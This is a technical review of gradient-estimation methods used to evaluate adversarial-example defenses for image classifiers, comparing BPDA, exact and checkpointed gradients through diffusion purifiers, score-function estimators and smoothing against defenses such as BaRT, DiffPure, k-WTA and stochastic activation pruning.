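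The simplest stand-in is the identity function. A purifier or compressor should return an image close to its input, so the attacker assumes $t(x;\theta)\approx x$ and sets $\tilde J_\theta$ to the identity matrix. Step 4 then changes nothing, and the attack needs no backward pass through the defense. But two functions can have similar values and very different derivatives. For example, a purifier that removed every small perturbation would return an image close to its input, but it would return nearly the same image for $x$ and $x+\delta$. Its Jacobian would therefore be close to zero in the direction of $\delta$, whereas the identity matrix leaves $\delta$ unchanged.

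The other common stand-in is a neural network trained to reproduce the transformation's output. It can represent operations that move pixels, such as flips and crops, which the identity can't. However, the attack uses the network's derivatives, which can be inaccurate even when training has matched the outputs closely. For example, a stand-in that differs from the real function by $0.001\sin(1000x)$ is never off by more than 0.001, but its derivative is off by as much as 1.

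### Why more draws don't remove the bias

If the attacker means to optimize the mean loss, the bias of the BPDA estimate is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(\tilde J_\theta - J_\theta)^\top v_\theta\big].$$

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula, so taking more of them doesn't help.

For example, suppose the defense mirrors a two-pixel image half of the time, and the loss equals the left pixel of the image the classifier receives. Then $v_\theta = (1,0)$ in every draw. Without mirroring, the correct gradient for the original image is also $(1,0)$. With mirroring, the classifier's left pixel is the original's right pixel, so the correct gradient is $(0,1)$. The two correct gradients average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the attacker should raise both pixels.

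The identity stand-in gives $(1,0)$ every time. It has no variance, so more draws don't improve it, and every signed step leaves the right-hand pixel unchanged. Each step raises the expected loss by half as much as it could. The squared bias is 0.5, which happens to equal the variance of one exact draw. A single exact draw therefore has the same expected squared error as the identity, and the average of two exact draws has half that error. Low variance went with strong attacks in the experiments on objectives above, but here the zero-variance estimate is worse once the attacker averages two or more exact draws.

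### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, a defense called Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) seemed far more robust than earlier ones. It applies randomly selected image transformations in random order. Some of them have no useful derivative, so its developers tested it using BPDA, with trained networks approximating those transformations.

Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT in 2022 and compared backward passes. Each draw applied ten transformations. The attack averaged the gradient of cross-entropy over draws and took 40 steps of size 4/255, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They used 1,000 Imagenette images and tested the results ten times. They also built a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, for which exact gradients exist throughout. Robust accuracy was as follows:

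| Defense | No attack | Trained BPDA | Identity | Exact where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable transformations only | 87.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 26.1% |
| Full BaRT | 88.1% | 52.3% | 36.5% | 25.2% |

The trained-BPDA attack used the identity for a few transformations, and the last attack on full BaRT used trained BPDA for the transformations without derivatives. On the differentiable version of BaRT, trained BPDA left robust accuracy 39 points higher than exact gradients did and 24 points higher than the identity did, so the attacker would have done better to ignore the transformations in the backward pass. The confidence intervals are about 0.3 points either way, far smaller than these gaps.

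The last column is nearly the same in both rows, so the few transformations without derivatives added almost no protection once the attacker differentiated the others correctly. Most of BaRT's apparent robustness came from evaluators approximating derivatives they could have computed.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the trained networks did so badly. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, in images 224 pixels wide, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther. Training may also have stopped at a poor fit. The networks were trained on untransformed images, but during the attack most of them received images that other transformations had already changed. Finally, the backward pass multiplies the Jacobians of all the transformations in a draw, so one bad approximation can ruin the result, and small errors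 build up. If each of ten approximations kept the gradient at a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the correct direction, and their errors were unrelated, the final similarity would be only about $0.9^{10} = 0.35$.

The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but the training criterion was also loose for this purpose. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1, while the attacker could change a pixel by at most 16/255, or 0.063. A network could therefore meet the criterion and still miss most of a perturbation's effect on the output.

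A trained stand-in can give a stronger attack than the identity. *Keep It Real* tested image-compression defenses, most of them deterministic, using a U-Net as the stand-in, a larger kind of network that combines fine detail with information from far across the image. With perturbations limited to 4/255 on ImageNet, the U-Net gave a stronger attack than the identity against all six defenses where the paper compared the two. Each U-Net had only one transformation to imitate, so errors couldn't build up along a chain as in BaRT.

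Backpropagating through the defense was the strongest of the three methods against four of the six defenses. On JPEG compression, where this gradient was a smooth approximation, the U-Net did slightly better. The other exception was Hyperprior, a learned compressor. Exact gradients left accuracy at 78.8%, the same as without an attack, while the identity reduced it to 10.9% and the U-Net to 1.0%. A correctly computed gradient can be useless to an attacker, and a smooth substitute then works much better.

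### Long purification chains

The steps of a diffusion or energy-based purifier are usually differentiable, but there are many of them, and each runs a deep network. Ordinary backpropagation stores every layer's intermediate values until the backward pass uses them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB. Du and colleagues tested an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 steps, and ran out of memory after 150 with a single CIFAR-10 image on a 16 GB processor.

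*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced a much-studied defense called DiffPure, got around this with the adjoint method. The method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation. A numerical solver computes the gradient by solving a related equation from the purified image back to the start, recomputing the images along the way instead of storing them. In theory, this gives the exact gradient of the continuous process, and the paper calls it the full gradient. But the real defense takes a limited number of discrete steps, and the solver adds errors, so the images recomputed in the backward pass can drift away from those in the forward pass.

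Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a shortened chain, which they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker builds a chain with few enough steps to fit in memory and backpropagates through it directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 74.4% robust accuracy under the adjoint attack and 46.8% under the surrogate attack. The surrogate gradient is biased because the defense runs a different chain. But Lee and Kim point out that fewer steps also add less randomness, so a shorter chain may reduce variance as well as memory use.

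The bias from shortening seems moderate. When Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps in the attack from 1 to 20, the attack became only slightly stronger, and with more noise in the purifier it sometimes became weaker. They recommended backpropagating through the full process where possible and using the surrogate otherwise. *ADBM* (2024) also described the adjoint attack as flawed, but argued that the surrogate is insufficient too because it doesn't compute the full gradient.

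Du and colleagues tested both methods again in 2026. Under the adjoint attack, DiffPure kept 91.7% accuracy, down from 93.3% without an attack, though this test used at most 100 images. The surrogate attack left 50.6% accuracy on 510 images, compared with 41.8% for exact gradients on the same images. The difference between the two attacks is larger than this 9-point gap, because the shortened chain had lower accuracy before the attack. The surrogate attack removed 36 points of accuracy, and the exact attack removed 52.

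On Du and colleagues' hardware, the surrogate took about 4 minutes per image, exact gradients took 18, and the adjoint attack, which was also the weakest of the three, took 23. They say larger batches would speed up the adjoint attack a little, but not enough to change the comparison much.

### Recomputing states instead of storing them

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem without approximating anything. The attacker first runs the purifier forward and saves only the image after each step, along with the random noise, and none of the network's internal values. The backward pass starts at the purified image. For each step, it loads the saved image $x_t$ and noise $z_t$, recomputes the one step that leads to $x_{t-1}$, and updates the gradient by the chain rule:

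$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} .$$

It then discards that step's internal values and moves on to the next. Only one step's internal values are in memory at a time, so memory use hardly depends on the length of the chain (the saved images take little space). For a diffusion purifier, the backward pass ends with the step where the defense first adds noise, which only multiplies the gradient by a positive constant and so doesn't change any signs.

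Du and colleagues found that checkpointing took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation for the same number of steps. One experiment attacking the score-based diffusion purifier, which uses a continuous-time model, took them nine days.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes a method of this type, called segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. It adds a loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from the matching image in the noise-adding phase. This loss is meant to supply a useful gradient in the middle of a very deep computation, where the classifier's gradient might vanish or explode. The attack left DiffPure with 46.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.6% for the adjoint attack. Against a purifier with a discrete-time diffusion model, it left 54.7%, compared with 75.0% for BPDA.

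Researchers disagree about whether these gradients were exact. Kang and colleagues describe the ordinary chain rule with recomputation, but Du and colleagues argue that the code uses the adjoint method for the continuous-time purifier and approximates the gradient through the added loss for the discrete one. When Du and colleagues rechecked the attack's images with 50 draws per prediction, robust accuracy was 61.6% and 67.7%. Their own exact-gradient attack, with the same kind of adaptive step size, reduced robust accuracy to 42.8% and 35.3%.

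Kassis and colleagues reimplemented the attack with their own exact gradients, which helps separate the effect of the added loss from that of gradient quality. On DiffPure, robust accuracy under a majority vote was 39.5% with or without the added loss. The added loss strengthened the attack by about 2 points on another purifier but weakened it by 9 points in an ImageNet test. It therefore seems to contribute little once the gradients are correct.

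### Exact gradients against BPDA on purifiers

The most direct comparison comes from Du and colleagues in May 2026. They attacked three purifiers on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step. Only the backward pass differed between the two attacks. With 50 draws per prediction at test time, robust accuracy was:

| Defense | No attack | BPDA | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
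| Score-based diffusion | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based, smooth activations | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The gaps of 41 to 44 points are far larger than the sampling error for 510 images, which is around 2 points. When the whole perturbation was instead limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, the gaps were in the same direction but smaller, at 12 to 31 points.

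The attacks used equal numbers of draws and steps, but BPDA used less computation because it skips the backward pass through the purifier. Du and colleagues didn't test whether BPDA could match the exact attack with more draws. It probably couldn't, given how much averaging it already did. Increasing the number of draws at test time from 1 to 50 raised robust accuracy under BPDA for all three defenses, for instance from 80.4% to 86.1% on score-based diffusion, but lowered it under the exact attack. Many of BPDA's single-draw successes therefore probably depended on a chance draw, whereas the exact attack had pushed the average prediction toward the wrong class.

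The energy-based result needs a qualification. One step of that purifier is

$$x' = x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \eta z,$$

where $U$ is the energy network, $\eta$ the step size and $z$ random noise. The Jacobian of this step is $I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x)$. The original defense used leaky ReLU activations, which make $U$ piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The Jacobian is then simply the identity, and the exact gradient is the same as the BPDA gradient. Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy network with smooth activations to make the comparison possible.

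Their paper describes the defense as falling from 54.9% under the original BPDA test to 6.1% under exact gradients, but the 6.1% comes from a different network, a version with smooth activations. The original network still scored 53.5% when they re-tested it under BPDA. The smooth version is clearly not robust. The original probably isn't either, since replacing its activations changed the available gradient more than it changed the purification, but the 6.1% figure doesn't establish that.

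Other studies also found BPDA weak here. Lee and Kim reported 75.6% robust accuracy under BPDA and 24.1% under their surrogate attack for GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses the input image to guide denoising. For DiffPure, the figures were 81.5% and 46.8%. Kassis and colleagues compared BPDA with exact gradients using 10 draws and up to 100 steps. Under a majority vote, switching to exact gradients lowered robust accuracy from 72.3% to 39.5% for DiffPure and from 53.5% to 16.8% for GDMP. When one wrong label in ten draws counted as a successful attack, the gap for DiffPure was only about 16 points (32.8% against 17.2%). BPDA thus looks stronger under this more lenient criterion, because an unlucky draw can count as a success.

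### When "exact" gradients are not exact

Checkpointing is exact only if the recomputed steps match the original ones, and Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. One was a rounding error. A popular solver library converts the time interval to a different number format, and checkpointing code that didn't account for this called the diffusion model at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. Some code also failed to reproduce the random noise. This noise mismatch hardly matters for a plain diffusion purifier, because each step adds noise that doesn't depend on the image and so disappears from the derivative. It matters when the noise affects a later computation that depends on the image.

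Leaving a path out of the gradient computation can do more damage. In a guided purifier, the input affects the output both through the noisy starting image and through the guidance at every step. Basic checkpointing code differentiates through only the first path. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software turns off by default.

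MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, is the extreme case. A backward pass that omits the guidance path gives no meaningful gradient, and MimicDiffusion's developers reported a robust accuracy of about 92%. Kassis and colleagues included that path and measured robust accuracies of 25.8% and 27.7% for two classifiers under a majority vote of 128 draws. These are lower than the figures for the ordinary purifiers that MimicDiffusion was supposed to improve on.

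A flawed full gradient can even do worse than BPDA. The earlier DiffHammer paper reported 36.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure using what it called full gradients, counting one wrong label in ten as a success. Kassis and colleagues got 32.8% with BPDA under the same criterion, although the two numbers come from different code. Their corrected gradients gave 17.2%. To guard against this kind of error, Du and colleagues compared checkpointed gradients with ordinary ones and found that they agreed to within about one part in a million. An attacker can run the same check on any purifier by using a chain short enough to fit in memory.

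Despite these results, Du and colleagues wrote in 2026 that evaluations of purifiers still often relied on approximate gradients because of memory limits. Checkpointing has mostly solved the memory problem, but exact gradients still take a long time to compute.

### When a biased gradient is worth using

If computation is scarce enough, a cheap biased gradient can be better than an expensive exact one. Suppose a stand-in has a squared bias of 0.64, either kind of gradient has a variance of 4 per draw, and an exact gradient costs two units of computation while the approximate one costs one. A budget of $B$ units per step buys $B$ approximate draws or $B/2$ exact draws. The expected squared errors are

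$$E_{\text{approx}} = 0.64 + \frac{4}{B}, \qquad E_{\text{exact}} = \frac{4}{B/2} = \frac{8}{B}.$$

The two errors are equal when $4/B = 0.64$, or $B = 6.25$. With 4 units, the approximate gradient has the lower error (1.64 against 2). With 20 units, the exact gradient has the lower error (0.40 against 0.84). With 200 units, the exact gradient's error is 0.04, while the approximate gradient's error is still 0.66, almost all of it bias.

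More generally, if an exact draw costs $c$ times as much as an approximate one and both have variance $\sigma^2$, the crossover is at

$$B^* = \frac{(c-1)\,\sigma^2}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The approximation compares better when exact gradients take more compute. In the tests by Du and colleagues, exact gradients took about 4.5 times as long as the surrogate. With the bias and variance of the example, that ratio would move the crossover to about 22 units, which is more than the 20 approximate draws per step that many attacks use. A larger bias makes the crossover come earlier. The very large gaps between BPDA and exact gradients on purifiers suggest that BPDA's bias there is large, so its crossover would come early.

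The formula describes a single step. Over a whole attack, some of the noise from different steps cancels, while a steady bias pushes the image the same wrong way each time. This favors exact gradients at smaller budgets than the formula suggests. But squared error exaggerates the effect of some kinds of bias, because it counts errors in the gradient's length, which don't affect a signed step.

### Altering the backward pass on purpose

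Athalye and colleagues noted that BPDA can be useful even on a network that is already differentiable, if the altered gradient is better for the attack. The skip gradient method is an example. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $r(h)$ to its input $h$. The backward pass through such a block normally multiplies the gradient by $I + R^\top$, where $R$ is the Jacobian of $r$. The skip gradient method uses

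$$I + \gamma R^\top$$

instead, with $\gamma$ below 1. The forward pass stays the same. In a network with many blocks, the full gradient is a sum over all paths, and a path that goes through $k$ of the corrections now has weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a path through four of them counts only a sixteenth as much as before.

Sitawarin and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ in the strengthened margin attack described earlier. This lowered robust accuracy after 800 steps from 58.3% to 51.7%, even though exact gradients were available. They also tried a linearized backward pass, which ignores the network's nonlinear activations, but it weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 65.2%. Both methods deliberately bias the gradient, and both came from research on making adversarial examples that transfer from one network to another.

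They attribute the skip gradient method's advantage to lower variance, because gradients along the skip connections carry simpler image features that differ less between draws. If this were the whole reason, the advantage should shrink as the attacker averages more draws. In their 200-step tests, the advantage was 3.7 points with 5 draws, 4.0 with 10 and 2.9 with 20. Repeated runs of these attacks can differ by about a point, so this is at most a weak decline. The altered gradient may also point toward perturbations that work on more draws, an effect that plain averaging wouldn't reproduce.

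The method's advantage grew with the length of the attack, from 0.6 points after 50 steps to 2.4 after 200 and 6.6 after 800. An evaluator who tries an altered backward pass for only 50 steps could easily conclude that it makes no difference.

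## Defenses with jumps or input-dependent randomness

An attacker who averages the exact gradients of unlimited draws can still get the wrong gradient if a tiny change to the image makes the output jump. This happens in defenses that round pixel values, take a hard vote or use a discontinuous activation function. The average can also be wrong when the image affects how likely each random choice is. For example, stochastic activation pruning drops neurons with small activations more often than those with large ones.

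### A gradient that no single draw contains

Suppose the input is one number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is 2 with probability $x$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is $2x$, so its gradient is 2. But within any draw the loss is constant, so its gradient is 0. EOT averages these zeros and returns 0 however many draws it uses. Its estimate therefore has a bias of −2 and a variance of 0.

A program would implement this loss by picking $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning 2 if $u < x$. The distribution of $u$ then doesn't depend on $x$, but the loss jumps where $x$ passes $u$. So jumps and input-dependent probabilities are often two descriptions of the same problem.

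If $x$ rises by a small amount $h$, the loss jumps by 2 in a fraction $h$ of the draws, so the expected loss rises by $2h$. A smaller $h$ makes jumps rarer but increases the slope across each one, $2/h$, so the average slope stays at 2. The derivative at a single point misses these jumps because the probability that $u$ equals $x$ is zero.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) surveys the conditions for moving a gradient inside an expectation. This is valid if the random numbers come from a fixed distribution and the loss is differentiable in the input for each draw. Kinks like those in ReLU are usually not a problem, because the loss is still continuous there.

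Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels meets this condition. An ordinary diffusion purifier also meets it. The distribution of its next image depends on the current image, but the attacker can write the next image as a smooth function of the current image and independent noise. A purifier that proposed random changes and then accepted or rejected them would not meet the condition, because a small change to the image could turn an acceptance into a rejection.

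### The missing term

Let draw $k$ have probability $\pi_k(x)$ and loss $L_k(x)$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla \sum_k \pi_k L_k = \sum_k \pi_k \nabla L_k + \sum_k L_k \nabla \pi_k = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L_k] + \mathbb{E}[L_k \nabla \log \pi_k],$$

where the last step uses $\nabla\pi_k = \pi_k\nabla\log\pi_k$. EOT estimates only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_k]$. The attacker can estimate the other term by multiplying each draw's loss by the gradient of that draw's log-probability, which is the score-function estimator.

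In the example at $x = 0.5$, the loss is 2 half the time. That outcome has log-probability $\log x$, with gradient $1/x = 2$, so the estimator returns $2 \times 2 = 4$. The rest of the time, the loss and the estimate are both 0. The estimate therefore has mean 2, which is the true gradient, and variance 4.

This estimator works with any loss the attacker can evaluate, including one with jumps, but the probabilities must change smoothly with the input and the set of possible outcomes must stay the same. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its mean is $\theta/2$, so the gradient of the mean is $+1/2$. The score-function estimator leaves out the new, larger outcomes that become possible as $\theta$ rises, so it gives $-1/2$ on average, and a signed step would go the wrong way.

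The variance can also be very large. In the example it is $4(1-x)/x$, which reaches 396 at $x = 0.01$. Subtracting a constant $\beta$, called a baseline, from the loss can reduce the variance. The mean doesn't change, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. At $x = 0.5$, a baseline of 1 makes the estimator return exactly 2 in every draw.

That baseline equals the mean loss, but at $x = 0.9$, using the mean loss of 1.8 as the baseline raises the variance from 0.44 to 28.4. Mohamed and colleagues also warn that a running average of the loss, a popular baseline in reinforcement learning, doesn't guarantee lower variance.

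A pruned network makes thousands of random choices per run. The log-probability of a draw is a sum over these choices, and the estimator multiplies every term by the same loss, including the terms for choices that hardly affect the loss. With five samples per step, Mohamed and colleagues had to use a step size ten times smaller for the score-function estimator than for ordinary per-draw gradients, even in a small logistic regression with 31 input features.

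The code is simple if the attacker can compute the log-probability $\log\pi$. Differentiating $L + [L - \beta]\log\pi$, with the bracket held constant in the backward pass, gives both terms of the gradient estimate.

### Smoothing, finite differences and smooth replacements

An attacker can also replace the jump with a ramp. In the example, the loss could rise linearly from 0 to 2 over an interval of width 0.2 centered on $u$. One draw in five then has a gradient of 10, and the others have a gradient of 0.

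Finite differences use only loss values. The attacker runs the defense at $x + h$ and $x - h$ and divides the difference in loss by $2h$.

Smoothing means adding noise to the input and optimizing the average loss over that noise. For Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $s$, the attacker estimates the gradient of this average loss by averaging $L(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon/s^2$. This is the score-function estimator applied to the attacker's own noise, so it works even if the defense is deterministic or its probabilities are unknown. Averaging backpropagated gradients at the noisy inputs would not be enough, because in the example those gradients are all still zero.

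At $x = 0.5$, these estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Mean | Variance | Runs of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of per-draw gradients | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score function | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Score function with a baseline of 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ramp of width 0.2 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Finite difference, $h = 0.1$, separate draws | 2 | 48 | 2 |
| Gaussian input noise, $s = 0.1$ | 2 | 196 | 1 |

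The last three rows show no bias only because the expected loss is a straight line. If the probability of a loss of 2 instead rose steeply around $x = 0.5$, following a normal cumulative distribution function with standard deviation 0.05, the true gradient there would be 16.0. The score-function estimator would still be correct on average, but the ramp and the finite difference would each average 9.5, and the input noise would average 7.1.

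A narrower ramp or a smaller $h$ or $s$ reduces this bias but raises the variance. Halving $h$ cuts the bias of a finite difference to about a quarter but roughly quadruples its variance. With signed steps, the bias hurts the attack only when the smoothing is wide enough to include jumps in the opposite direction.

In a deep network, attackers often use the ramp only in the backward pass, as in BPDA. Athalye and colleagues did this in 2018 against thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones marking which thresholds it exceeds. The attack that the defense's developers had built for these discrete inputs left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50%, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Using ramps in the backward pass lowered accuracy to 0%.

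Attacks on a hard vote usually replace it with the mean probability, which is smooth. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did this against EMPIR, a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). After 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, EMPIR's accuracy was 1.5%. Its developers had reported 13.5% at the much looser limit of 0.1, but they used only 40 steps, so the smoother objective may not explain the whole difference.

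### Smoothing a network that jumps everywhere

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020) bases a defense on jumps in the network's output. Its activation function keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which neurons are among the $k$ largest, which makes the output jump. The network is deterministic, so repeated runs on the same image give the same output, and averaging them has no effect.

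Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the logit margin along a random direction, it jumped many times within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range and stayed roughly constant between jumps. The exact gradient gives only the slope within one of these tiny plateaus, which carries no information about the next jump.

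They therefore smoothed the loss with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was 8/255, the same as the perturbation limit. They used up to 20,000 noisy copies of the image per step and ran PGD for 100 steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% for a normally trained network, and from the reported 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without the new activation function would have been more robust. The attack works because the smoothed gradient is a biased estimate of the network's exact gradient, which is useless beyond a tiny distance.

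It isn't entirely clear what they averaged. Their text describes finite differences, but the formula in their appendix averages backpropagated gradients, which would leave out the jumps. Finite differences seem more likely. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for an attack library, adapts the attack and describes it as estimating the gradient from queries alone. In a test on five images, too few to measure the benefit, its version with 300 noise samples per step left one image correctly classified, while the library's ordinary PGD left three.

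According to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, the attack code used 100 noisy copies per step at first, 1,000 from the 20th step and 20,000 from the 40th. A rough calculation shows what the larger numbers bought. Suppose the attacker compares losses at $n$ pairs of points, $x+\varepsilon$ and $x-\varepsilon$, and the smoothed loss is nearly linear over that distance. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the smoothed gradient is then about

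$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With 100 copies, or 50 pairs, the similarity is 0.13, rising to 0.37 with 1,000 copies and 0.87 with 20,000. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the extra noise from the jumps. Finite differences need so many samples because each pair measures the slope in only one direction, whereas a useful backward pass would give all 3,072 derivatives at once.

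The growing schedule uses fewer evaluations in the early steps, when a rough direction may be enough. It saves less on an image that needs all 100 steps, which takes about 1.2 million evaluations instead of 2 million. Later work reached nearly the same success with far fewer evaluations.

### Stochastic activation pruning

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) added random pruning to networks that were already trained. For a layer with activations $h_j$, the defense makes $r$ random picks with replacement, choosing neuron $j$ each time with probability $p_j = |h_j|/\sum_k |h_k|$. It sets every neuron that it never picked to zero. It divides each survivor by its chance of surviving,

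$$q_j = 1 - (1-p_j)^r,$$

so that the mean of each activation stays at $h_j$.

Since $q_j$ depends on the image, the full gradient includes the score-function term. The attack that Athalye and colleagues describe omits this term and only sums per-draw gradients. The attack in the original pruning paper also omits it and only averages per-draw gradients.

The omission can be large. Consider how one positive activation $h$ affects its own pruned value, which is $h/q$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The mean is $h$, with slope 1. If the attack differentiates through the division by $q$, the average per-draw slope is

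$$q\,\frac{d}{dh}\Big(\frac{h}{q}\Big) = 1 - \frac{h}{q}\frac{dq}{dh} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda}{e^\lambda - 1},$$

where $\lambda = rp$ is the expected number of times the defense picks the neuron. The approximation holds for a wide layer, where one activation hardly changes the total. The average slope is 0.69 for $\lambda = 2$, 0.42 for $\lambda = 1$ and only 0.05 for $\lambda = 0.1$. A rarely picked neuron has nearly the same value whenever it survives, so its activation matters almost entirely through its chance of survival.

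If the attack code instead holds $q$ constant in the backward pass, the average slope is $q \times 1/q = 1$, which is correct for the mean activation. The nonlinear layers after it introduce some error.

The 2018 attack nevertheless reduced accuracy to 0%, but against a weakened version of the defense. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) traces the mistake to Carlini's re-implementation. The original defense averages its outputs over many runs, but the re-implementation used only one, so it needed twice as many picks per layer as the original paper prescribed to keep accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%. Doubling the picks reduced the pruning and the noise. It also made the missing term smaller, because it raised $\lambda$ for an average neuron from 1 to 2.

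Dhillon and Carlini restored the prescribed number of picks and averaged the outputs over 100 runs. Even with more than 10,000 steps, the old attack then produced the chosen wrong class less than half the time at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The later single-draw rerun in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* used the 2018 settings, so its 100% success rate probably doesn't apply to the corrected defense either.

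Adversarial examples made on the unpruned network did better, with a targeted success rate of 70%. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA with the unpruned network as the stand-in. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense is broken, but by a different attack from the one first credited with breaking it.

Pruning rescales the remaining activations so that the mean of each activation stays the same, which helps explain why this worked. A network made only of linear layers would have the same expected output with and without pruning, so its unpruned gradient would be the exact gradient of the expected output. That gradient would include the score-function term's contribution without its noise. A real network isn't linear, so its unpruned gradient is biased, but the bias was evidently small enough for the attack to succeed.

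Dhillon and Carlini attribute the old attack's failure partly to gradient masking, where the defense hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. They didn't try adding the score-function term, so their experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the missing term and how much from noise.

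## Dividing a compute budget between samples and steps

An attacker who has a usable gradient for each draw can use extra computation to average more draws at each step or to take more steps. Averaging makes each step's direction more reliable. Taking more steps lets the attack follow the gradient as it changes, and some of the noise cancels across steps even without the extra averaging.

### What steps times draws measures

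*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* measures an attack's strength by the number of gradients it computes, $C = k \times m$, where $k$ is the number of steps and $m$ is the number of draws per step.

The paper measures an attack's strength by its total number of draws, so one step with 100 draws counts as equal to 100 steps with one draw each. It uses this measure to compare attacks fairly and doesn't look for the best split between draws and steps.

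Running time is proportional to this count when the hardware is full. Suppose a GPU can process 64 inputs at once. An evaluator with thousands of images can fill it with 64 different images, and each group of 64 then takes $k \times m$ passes. An attacker with a single image can fill the GPU with draws of that image. Twenty draws take about as long as one, so running time depends almost entirely on the number of steps. Steps can't run in parallel, because each one starts where the last one ended. For this attacker, 100 steps with 20 draws could finish up to 20 times faster than 2,000 steps with one draw, although both need 2,000 gradient computations.

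Backpropagating through a diffusion purifier often takes so much memory that none is left for parallel draws. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that ordinary backpropagation through five denoising steps of a 2 GB diffusion model can take 25 GB. Checkpointing frees memory for more parallel draws but makes each one slower.

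The count also gives every gradient computation equal weight, although the compute each one takes varies across defenses. *ADBM* attacked purifiers with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. Against DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, that meant 400,000 calls to the denoising network per image. The same 4,000 computations on an ordinary classifier would take little compute. Even within one defense, a BPDA gradient that skips the purifier takes much less compute than an exact one.

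### What convergence theory predicts

Sitawarin and colleagues base their analysis on a standard result for stochastic gradient descent. If the objective is smooth and convex, the variance of the gradient estimate is at most $\sigma^2$, and the step size is suitable, then the error after $T$ steps is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right).$$

The error is the gap between the objective value reached and the best possible one. (An attacker maximizes the objective, so the matching condition is concavity.) The $1/T$ term would remain even with perfect gradients, and the other term comes from noise.

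Averaging $m$ draws per step divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt m$. With a budget of $C$ gradient computations, the attacker can afford $T = C/m$ steps, and the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(\frac{m}{C} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{C}}\right).$$

The noise term depends only on the total budget, not on the number of draws per step, $m$. The other term grows with $m$, because taking more draws per step leaves fewer steps. By this bound, an attacker with a fixed budget should take one draw per step.

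The penalty for averaging can be relatively small, though, when the gradient is noisy. With the hidden constants set to 1, $C = 400$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bound is 0.053 for one draw per step and 0.10 for 20 draws. With $\sigma = 5$, the bounds are 0.253 and 0.30. If draws run in parallel and the number of steps is fixed, averaging is worthwhile until the noise term is smaller than the $1/T$ term.

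Attacks on neural networks break several of the assumptions. The loss isn't a concave function of the image, and for general functions, comparable bounds guarantee only that the attack finds a point where the gradient is small. That point may not fool the classifier. The loss also isn't smooth if the defense has jumps. Bounded variance is the most reasonable assumption, since the attack stays close to the original image.

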